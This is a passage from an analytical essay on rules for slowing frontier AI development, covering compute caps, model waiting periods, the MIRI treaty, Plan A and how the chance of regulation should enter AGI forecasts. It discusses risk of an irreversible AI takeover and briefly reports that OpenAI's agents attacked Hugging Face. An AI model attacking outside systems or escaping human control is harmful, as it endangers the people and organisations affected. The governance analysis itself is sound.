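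China has responded to the export controls with subsidies. In 2024 the government and state banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a new fund for the domestic chip industry. The controls also guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers, because buyers in China could no longer rely on Nvidia. If those chipmakers eventually match Nvidia, the United States will have delayed Chinese AI for some years and, by doing so, lost its main means of delaying it again.

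## How much time proposed rules could buy

Few of the measures that governments and companies have tried since 2023 came with an estimate of how much time they would gain. In the second half of 2026, researchers proposed rules to slow frontier AI development and tried to calculate how much delay they would cause.

Larsen and Dean point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that a rule can slow AI only by reducing an input to research, such as computing power or labour, or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. The main proposals limit four different things.

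| What the rule limits | How it slows progress | Example | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Smaller training runs, fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers | No training runs above 10^24 operations | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| The share of computing power spent on capabilities research | The same, while customers keep their service | At most 15% of a company's computing power | The purpose of each workload |
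| The AI models that may do AI research | A longer wait before each new model can help to build the next | Only models at least nine months old | Whether a model's work counts as AI research |
| The assessed risk of a company's operations | A company has to slow down when it cannot work safely at full speed | Less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | The risk itself, which is a matter of judgement |

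### Four options for the United States

In August the AI Futures Project described four policies that the US government could impose on American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the group regards as a stopgap. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, so they could not train frontier models. Their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data.

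The second option sets minimum shares of computing power for two uses, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave a company at most 5% for improving capabilities. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because many projects are both. Publication makes this less of a problem, because a company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would pay for all the work and share the benefits with its competitors. The group still assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing power on them directly.

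A safety minimum might not gain any time on its own. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In this model, giving safety research more computing power delays new capabilities if that power comes from capabilities research, but not if it comes from customers. A company willing to lose revenue could therefore meet a 25% safety minimum by serving fewer customers, unless a customer minimum prevented it.

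Under the third option, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a new generation appears every three months, their best AI researcher would be three generations old. This would slow a company's research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, but much more once each generation greatly speeds up work on the next. The rule would therefore add the most time when the transition would otherwise be fast, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it. In the group's model, the rule allows faster progress than the two minimums at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

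The last option limits risk directly. The government would set a ceiling on the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that chance. The rule would not impose a fixed delay, because a company that found safer methods could go faster.

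The group gives an example in which the step from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It thinks capping the risk at roughly 1% a month might reduce that chance to around 40%. But a monthly cap permits more total risk the longer the transition lasts. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1% a month, the total would reach 40% after 17 months. If the cap stretched the step to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a cap of just under 0.6% a month.

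In August the group thought a well-run version of this option would be ideal. By December it had concluded that such rules were not the right way to pace AI for now, as Lifland reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

### A 15% cap on capabilities research

Larsen and Dean's November proposal simplifies the compute rules to a single cap. From January 2027, no company would spend more than 15% of its computing power on capabilities research, which includes any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example spends about 66% of its computing power on capabilities research without restrictions, so the cap would cut the computing power for that research to less than a quarter of what it would otherwise use.

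A simple calculation gives a similar delay. The cap divides the computing power available for capabilities research by 4.4. At the background rates that Genewein and colleagues give, cheaper chips and rising investment together multiply computing power by 3.75 each year. The company would therefore need about 13 months of growth to regain the computing power it had for capabilities research before the cap.

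A cap on the share of computing power that companies can use for research cuts research once, after which computing power for research grows as fast as before. A limit on the total stock of chips stops that growth, so each year companies fall further behind where they would have been without it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the second kind of limit. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete, because algorithmic progress depends on experiments that need computing power. But the model assumes that software improvements alone cannot set off an intelligence explosion, so it is of little use for predicting the fastest transitions.

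Even a single cut in computing power could matter more in a fast transition. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, the cap's 4.4-fold cut in computing power would make the explosion take 2.8 times as long. A transition of just under seven months, as in the earlier example with automated research, would then take about 19 months, or about a year longer. An 18-month transition would take more than four years, or over two and a half years longer.

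These estimates depend heavily on when the rule starts. The AI Futures Project modeled its August options using the median parameters of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and assumed that the two minimums took effect when AI reached the Automated Coder milestone. Larsen and Dean's cap would probably start earlier, so part of their year might pass before the transition begins. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that an early start delays the Automated Coder more and lengthens the period after it less. Larsen and Dean published in a hurry and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

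Enforcing the cap requires reliable accounts of how companies use their chips. Under the proposal, companies would log every workload, classify it and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every pacing rule needs such accounts, even one that isn't about computing power. Without them, a company could do the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors.

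In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total computing power, a company that cheated could use 21% for capabilities instead of 15%, and the 13 months in the simple calculation would shrink to about 10.

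### Waiting periods

Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model can be used for AI research, similar to the nine-month rule but lasting only 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Most of the benefit would therefore come after AI had taken over the research, when each wait holds up more progress. These estimates are generous to the rule because they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

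Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff. The company's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. A waiting period causes more delay because it applies to every new AI model, while the postponement happens only once.

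California may be the first place to vote on such rules. On 8 December, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power spent on frontier research and impose a waiting period on new models. Both rules would take effect on 1 April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development.

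### Why domestic rules gain about a year

Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would slow American companies by a year. The AI Futures Project separately estimates that the United States would tolerate a slowdown for about a year, because it expects China to need that long to catch up if American development stopped. A rule that only slowed development would use up the American lead more gradually than a halt would.

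Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international ban on superintelligence, estimate that a unilateral American pause would gain around six months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is about nine times as much computing power, not a few months of research. Amodei, quoted in Iyer's *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (2026), sees a "strong chance" of gaining at least a year or two if each country slows itself and the United States also blocks theft and shipments of AI hardware to China.

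Lifland thinks a year or two is far too little, because making the risk of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible American lead.

The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years, and potentially decades, because it removes the need to stay ahead of a rival who has not slowed down. How long the agreement lasts depends on whether its members keep to it and whether anyone outside it can catch up. The MIRI researchers expect that if the United States and China stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

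Such an agreement also takes longer to prepare. The US government can choose auditors for American companies by itself, but under this agreement it would have to settle on auditors with China. Governments can tamper with data centres in ways that most companies would not attempt, so inspectors would need better equipment. If leaders wanted an agreement before these preparations were finished, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

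### Ten years under Plan A

The most detailed plan for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, so the ten-year delay is a goal it considers plausible and is not based on an estimate of how long such agreements usually last.

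Under the plan, the United States and China pause most progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Researchers may look for better algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Capabilities then grow mainly through added computing power. Forethought explains that this is probably safer than relying on more efficient software, because developers can use very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow.

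Plan A therefore limits software progress, whereas the domestic caps limit a different input. Under the plan, total computing power still grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040, but software stays far behind what it could have been.

### A ban on large training runs

MIRI's researchers propose limiting both computing power and software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training after pretraining.

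These limits are very strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, used about four times the maximum, and a model trained with 10^26 operations, Kaplan's upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, would use 100 times the maximum. People could keep using existing models. The limits were set low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group below the limit could not easily train a forbidden model. Governments would search for existing chips and track new ones from the factory. This is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI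 chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

A council initially made up of the United States and China would run the agreement by consensus. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run on site, and the treaty's technical staff could pause a run that alarmed them. A country could request an inspection of a suspicious facility at short notice. Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and could escalate, as a last resort, to cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence.

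The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues think compliance can be checked because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. The checks would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The draft agreement has no end date. Governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a track record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They admit that the agreement might fail sooner, and they don't estimate its chances of lasting any given length of time. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it no longer had the means to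 build a superintelligence. In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed the plan would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but they saw no political will to do so.

### Better algorithms under a cap

If algorithms keep improving, a limit on computing power becomes less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would match a present-day run of 10^26 after a little over four years. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to a single chip within two and a half years and eventually monitor ordinary computers.

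Progress can also come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of normal progress would. Kaplan reports that recent gains in capability have come mostly from better algorithms, which makes the problem look more serious.

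The MIRI draft responds by restricting the research, and Plan A responds by controlling which algorithms companies may use. A reader of the Plan A announcement complained that researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another reader thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. If so, someone with a few chips could make little use of the published discoveries. The 90% figure is uncertain, and a single algorithm that works at small scale might be enough to end the delay.

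Other people hope that a shortage of chips would also slow the discovery of algorithms. In the same discussion, someone from Lightcone, an organisation that worked on Plan A, suggested heavily restricting the supply of computing power but letting algorithmic research continue, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. In the earlier example, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 6.3 years if algorithms improve at their background rate and the stock of chips stays fixed. For it to take 15 years, the shortage would have to make algorithmic progress 2.4 times slower, and for 30 years, almost five times slower. The smaller slowdown seems possible if most experiments need large numbers of chips, but the larger one would be hard to achieve once AI could choose experiments better than people can.

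*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) estimates how long a leader could pause before a rival with fewer chips caught up. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but warns that AI doing the research could speed up progress. A limit on computing power without effective control of research could therefore gain several years, but it is a weak basis for a ban that has to last decades.

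### A sudden jump when a deal ends

Plan A would leave the world with far more computing power than it was using to advance AI. Forethought calculates that if the agreement collapsed, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also immediately use all the algorithms the consortium had published but banned.

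A policy can postpone superintelligence but also make the last part of the transition much shorter. Suppose that without the deal, a one-year intelligence explosion would have begun in early 2030. If the deal collapsed in early 2033 and the explosion then took two weeks, superintelligence would arrive about two years later than it otherwise would have, but governments would have two weeks to respond to the explosion instead of a year.

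Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to prevent a collapse. The United States would place nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would place its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. The chips would also need regular messages from the rival government to keep running. Forethought sees three difficulties. A country might take days to detect cheating, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. The cheating country might have prepared to defend its data centres. The victim might also decide not to retaliate, because it would lose its own data centres too.

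The third difficulty worries Forethought most. Before an attack, the United States would have less than twice as much computing power as China. Retaliation would leave each country with only the chips it had kept in storage, and the United States would have about ten times as many of these as China. If the United States cheated and China's leaders responded by destroying the data centres, they would weaken their own position in the race that followed. They would do it only if they were convinced that a fast intelligence explosion endangered everyone.

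AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to cause rapid progress later: somebody must reverse or evade the limit suddenly, and AI must be able to catch up with where it would have been. A government that relaxed its rules gradually would avoid the first condition. Stopping the construction of data centres would make catching up harder, and Forethought leans towards starting that way, with software improving slowly on a fixed stock of chips. If this proved to be a mistake, governments could add chips later, whereas they would struggle to destroy thousands of valuable data centres. The disadvantage is that secret projects can copy better software more easily than they can obtain chips.

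The MIRI agreement would still leave a surplus, though a smaller one, because existing chips would keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might therefore break out quickly. If the members also dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues rejected this as too costly and relied on inspections and enforcement instead. The problem matters least for domestic rules that last about a year, since companies would have little time to build up unused capacity.

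### Undeclared projects

Some research might continue secretly in countries that joined an agreement, or openly in countries that didn't. MIRI's researchers reply that the agreement doesn't need every country to join. A coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter or detect most attempts elsewhere. A frontier project needs thousands of specialised chips, which makes it much harder to hide than ordinary software development.

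Carlsmith finds this convincing for computing power but much less so for algorithms. The United States might become confident that China wasn't building new data centres, but ruling out a secret, state-approved research group would be much harder, a problem Carlsmith compares with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Governments would need dangerously intrusive surveillance to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research.

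Undeclared projects limit how long an agreement can last, but the agreement could still gain time. If Carlsmith's rates apply, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need more than four years to make up the deficit. Governments could lengthen that time by finding more of the hidden chips or by tightening the limits as algorithms improved.

### Misuse and mistakes

Officials who can stop a company's research can also use that power to favour its competitors. The AI Futures Project considers compute caps less open to this abuse than risk assessments. A cap applies the same percentage to every company, so an official who ignored a violation would leave fairly clear evidence. A risk assessment depends on judgement, so it would be hard to prove that an assessor had been biased against a company the government disliked.

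An international agreement raises larger worries because it would concentrate chips in monitored facilities and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these measures, but argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

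Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulators. Aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any, and a regulator could likewise approve AI systems without controlling them. No comparable neutral body exists between the United States and China. To judge whether a new system was safe, international inspectors might need to see its most valuable secrets, and each country would assume that the other's inspectors would pass them on. The countries could share everything, but the leader would then give up its advantage. They could instead refuse to approve any new systems, but that would make the agreement harder to sustain.

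Governments might also write bad rules. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that pacing is popular but nobody has agreed on how it would work, and expects policymakers to choose a flawed mechanism if researchers don't develop a good one in time. Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), is less worried about such mistakes, because badly designed regulation will very often still slow AI, even if unintentionally.

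Grace is right about crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. But a rule can also fail because it doesn't slow AI development at all. A minimum safety standard that companies meet at their customers' expense would not delay superintelligence, and neither would a threshold that new algorithms had made obsolete. Politicians might then believe they had dealt with the problem, and a costly failure could make voters less willing to try again.

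### Preparing first

The Institute for Progress would rather prepare for a slowdown than begin one. It proposes 23 measures that should be worthwhile even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. They should concern only serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries or creating an agency that a government would be likely to misuse.

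Several of the measures would make later restrictions easier to enforce. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. The centre and the industry would work together to develop ways to verify what chips are doing, and to get a data centre built that outsiders could fully inspect. Intelligence agencies would learn to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation. The government would also use its existing dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines and verification measures.

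None of this directly delays superintelligence, and some of it could bring superintelligence sooner. IFP also recommends expanding the electricity supply and making data centres easier to build in the United States, and tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The aim is to extend the American lead so that the government has more time and leverage to manage the risks.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down now, with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. The AI Futures Project and IFP agree on much of the preparatory work, including transparency and verification, and disagree mainly about what to do before that work is finished. The AI Futures forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. If it arrived in 2030, the government could test IFP's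 verification tools before it needed them, but if it arrived in 2027, the government would have to rely on rules it had hardly tried.

Carlsmith thinks a lack of political will is the main obstacle to any serious restraint, but that people judge the prospects too much by today's politics. Voters and leaders may change their minds as AI visibly transforms the world, and AI could help with monitoring and enforcement. Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation with real penalties is fairly likely, though it may be too weak to be effective.

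If a large group of countries committed to restraint, Carlsmith thinks they could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous systems for at least a few years, and potentially much longer. That is probably more time than the United States could gain alone. But Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades, mainly because algorithms are hard to control. If Carlsmith is right, Plan A's target of ten years is ambitious, and the decades that MIRI's researchers want would require more control over research than any government yet knows how to achieve safely.

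## Regulation as a variable in forecasts

How much any of these rules should change a forecast depends on how likely governments are to adopt them. Many published dates for AGI and superintelligence don't account for that likelihood, and not all forecasters say so. Readers often compare the dates as though they were all forecasts of the same thing.

### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

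A conditional forecast applies only if a given assumption holds. For example, an engineer might predict that a bridge will open in June if the city council approves the money. An all-things-considered forecast also accounts for the chance that the assumption fails. If the council has a 50% chance of approving the money, the all-things-considered probability of a June opening is at most 50%.

The councillors need the conditional forecast because they are deciding whether to approve the money. A shopkeeper thinking of moving next to the bridge needs the all-things-considered forecast, and a confident prediction of June in the newspaper would mislead them.

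Technical models of AI nearly always produce conditional forecasts, because they extrapolate trends in chips, spending and algorithms and include nothing that could interrupt them. Chalmers acknowledged this condition with the phrase "absent defeaters". Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses scaling laws to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, gave a median arrival year of 2036. But *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that the default inputs extrapolate past trends and are not the "all-things-considered view" of Epoch's staff, so someone could trust the model completely and still expect transformative AI later than 2036.

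### What the published forecasts assume

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, it asked 2,778 researchers for predictions, including when AI would reach human level. Some predicted when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group answered a similar question about occupations instead of tasks, without that assumption, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

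In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that respondents might have expected major disruption to science. If that explained the whole gap, disruption would account for 69 years. But the people who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and may have pictured robots as well as software. Wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The gap is therefore weak evidence about what researchers expect from politics.

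The assumption is ambiguous. A world war would clearly count as a major negative disruption, but a treaty against large training runs might not, especially to a respondent who approved of it. The survey also asked what machines could do, and told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". So a law that kept companies from using such machines would not affect the forecast, but one that slowed the research would make it too early.

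One question in the survey is about something close to this transition. Assuming that machines could already do every task better than people, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The remaining 40% includes many scenarios, one of which is a lasting ban.

The AI Futures Project has published forecasts that predict government action and others that assume it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare in August that *AI 2027* was its best guess, at each point, about what would happen next, so the scenario included a guess about how governments would behave. The group's more recent timelines assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. *AI 2040: Plan A* makes the opposite assumption, that governments follow the group's main recommendations, and most of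 the remaining detail predicts what would happen then.

Forecasts that allow for regulation are easy to confuse with purely technical ones in conversation. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo put the median date for full automation of AI research at the end of 2028 without stating an assumption about policy. If that date already allowed for a possible slowdown, his purely technical forecast would be earlier.

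Forecasting platforms usually ask only when something will happen. Metaculus, for example, has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Forecasters who expect a ban should therefore give a later date.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does, and the median answer was 2050.

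The first number takes every possibility into account, but the year assumes that AGI arrives this century. It leaves out futures in which, for example, a ban, a war or a technical obstacle prevents that. The institute's heading omits this condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Multiplying the two medians, which is only approximately right, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between the dates the experts gave, it would reach 50% around 2057.

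The panel also defined AGI as a "commercially available" system. A law that stopped companies from selling such a system would postpone AGI by this definition, even if one company was already using it to build a superintelligence.

| Forecast | Assumption in the wording | Should someone who expects a long ban on AI development give a later date? |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, all tasks | No major negative disruption to science | Unclear, because the ban might count as a disruption |
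| Grace and colleagues, all occupations | None about disruption | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, since August 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | None about policy | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median year of AGI | AGI arrives before 2100 | Yes, unless the ban would last past 2100 |

### Putting regulation into the forecast

A forecaster can turn a conditional forecast into an all-things-considered one with a simple formula. Let q be the probability that governments adopt strong regulation in time to affect the outcome. Then

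P(superintelligence by a given date) = (1 − q) × P(without strong regulation) + q × P(with strong regulation).

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by the start of 2035 without strong regulation and a 10% chance with it. Each percentage point added to q, the probability of strong regulation, then lowers the overall chance by 0.7 points.

To see what happens to the median date, suppose also that both probabilities build up evenly from the start of 2027.

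| Probability of strong regulation (q) | Superintelligence by 2035 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | Start of 2032 |
| 5% | 76.5% | About three months later |
| 20% | 66% | About a year later |
| 50% | 45% | After 2035 |

A one-in-five chance of a restriction that would nearly rule out superintelligence by 2035 moves the median forecast by only a year, but it raises the chance that superintelligence is still far away in 2035 from 20% to 34%. Forecasters who publish only a median therefore understate the importance of regulation.

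The 10% chance of superintelligence by 2035 under strong regulation is as uncertain as q, because the regulation might collapse, as Carlsmith expects of any pause that has to last for decades. If that chance were 40%, a q of 20% would give a total of 72% instead of 66%.

Policies also vary in strength, and the formula can include a term for each. In the example, a domestic rule that delayed superintelligence by one year would lower its probability by 2035 from 80% to 70%. If such a rule has a 40% chance, a strong international agreement has a 10% chance, and otherwise neither is adopted, the overall probability is 69%. The domestic rule accounts for four points of the reduction and the agreement for seven, although the rule is four times as likely.

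### How likely strong regulation is

Plan A proposes a ten-year slowdown by the United States and China. Its authors put the chance that the plan "or something like it" will happen at 5–20%, according to the summary published by 80,000 Hours. In the example, a 5% chance gives a total of 76.5%, and a 20% chance gives 66%.

Kevin Frazier, the host of Lawfare's podcast, gave more precise figures in an episode with Kokotajlo. He said that Kokotajlo now considered Plan A 18% likely and the default of racing ahead 20% likely, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute either number. If the group's five options are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the other three share the remaining 62%. Those three are a slowdown of a few months that preserves the American lead, the same slowdown combined with efforts to hold China back, and a complete shutdown.

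Kokotajlo therefore seems to think that governments will probably do something, but probably not enough to delay superintelligence by many years. However, q in the formula should be somewhat higher than 18%, because a complete shutdown would also count as strong regulation.

These estimates come from people who want the policy to happen, which could bias them upwards. Still, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that any major deal with China seemed unlikely, as did anything that made companies go much slower than they could. Kokotajlo also doubted that anybody knows what will be politically feasible. In Kokotajlo's view, people in Washington are good at judging what could pass today but bad at judging what could pass in a few years, once AI has changed the world.

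Other published probabilities concern weaker measures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both.

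The near miss suggests governments may act sooner than the panel expected. But even a restriction that counted would be little evidence about q, because blocking a release doesn't necessarily slow research.

Public opinion gives some reason to expect stronger measures. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press article by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), describes a poll in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that fewer than half attach as much importance to competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

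Demand for slower development is high, but the polls don't show that it rose during 2026. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) already put the share at 63%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and a few weeks later it found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents held this view. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so small differences between their results mean little. But a large shift after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July would probably have been visible in the polls by the autumn.

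People can also agree with a pollster without giving anything up. Politicians respond more to issues that decide votes, and people who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too high on public salience. The same mistake would matter in the Plan A scenario, where AI is the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election. Voters don't yet trust either party more on AI, though 67% disapprove of Trump's handling of it. A candidate in 2028 could try to win votes by promising to slow AI down, but nobody has shown that this would work.

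### Whether regulation should be a central variable

The best reason to make regulation central is the size of its possible effect. An agreement that the United States and China enforced might reduce the chance of superintelligence by 2035 from 80% to 10%, and few technical discoveries would do that. Forecasters who leave regulation out and then present the result as the date they expect have in effect set q to zero, which is itself a very confident political forecast.

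Sudden political change is hard to rule out. In the spring of 2020, governments told about half the world's population to stay at home, which would have seemed politically impossible a year earlier. Most lifted those rules within about two years, so a government that can impose a drastic measure quickly may not be able to sustain it.

A sceptic can reply that nobody has a good base rate for q, because the estimate depends largely on which past technologies AI is compared to. Human cloning and American nuclear power suggest a high q, while cars, electricity and computers, which spread with few restrictions in their early years, suggest a low one. AI researchers are poorly placed to settle the matter, as Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's path.

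A bad guess at q can produce a larger error than leaving regulation out. If the true value of q is 20%, a forecaster who ignores regulation overstates the chance of superintelligence by 2035 by 14 points, while one who guesses 50% understates it by 21. But any guess between zero and 40% would be closer to the truth than ignoring regulation, so the lack of a base rate is more a reason to avoid extreme values of q than to omit q.

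The sceptic's case is stronger for the laws that governments are most likely to pass. If a tax doubled the price of AI chips and companies kept spending the same amount, they could buy half as many chips, but at tenfold annual growth in effective compute they would make up the loss in less than four months. Mandatory testing before release might not delay the frontier at all. A forecaster who expects only laws of this kind can reasonably ignore them, because their effects are much smaller than the uncertainty about the technology.

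That uncertainty is very large. The 2024 version of the survey paper reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 22 years before it could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. AI reached that level in about three years. In the formula, with q fixed at 20%, increasing the probability without regulation from 40% to 90% raises the total from 34% to 74%, a wider range than we get by varying q from 5% to 50%.

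A single combined number can also hide what a forecaster believes about the technology. Suppose two people each give superintelligence a 45% chance by 2035. One puts the chance at 80% without regulation and gives strong regulation a 50% chance. The other puts these figures at 54% and 20%. The shared total doesn't show that they disagree by 26 points about the technology and 30 points about regulation. Evidence that AI research was accelerating should surprise the second person much more than the first. If both were wrong about the technology, they could also blame politics afterwards.

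Regulation should be central to any date that claims to be all-things-considered, but it shouldn't be blended into the technical estimate. Forecasters can keep the two separate by publishing their forecast without strong regulation, their forecast with it, the probability of strong regulation (q), and what they count as strong. Anyone who disagrees with their political forecast can then use a different q and keep the technical work.

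### When regulation responds to AI

The example has so far treated q as independent of how AI develops, but governments will react to what AI can do and to the accidents it causes. The formula is still correct if the probability "without strong regulation" describes the futures in which governments choose not to regulate, and those futures may differ from the average one.

Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without regulation, superintelligence is certain by 2035 if progress is fast and has a 60% chance if it is slow, for an average of 80%. Strong regulation reduces the chance to 10% in both cases. Overall, q is 20%.

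- **Fast progress alarms governments.** They regulate in 40% of the fast futures and in none of the slow ones. The chance of superintelligence by 2035 is 62%.
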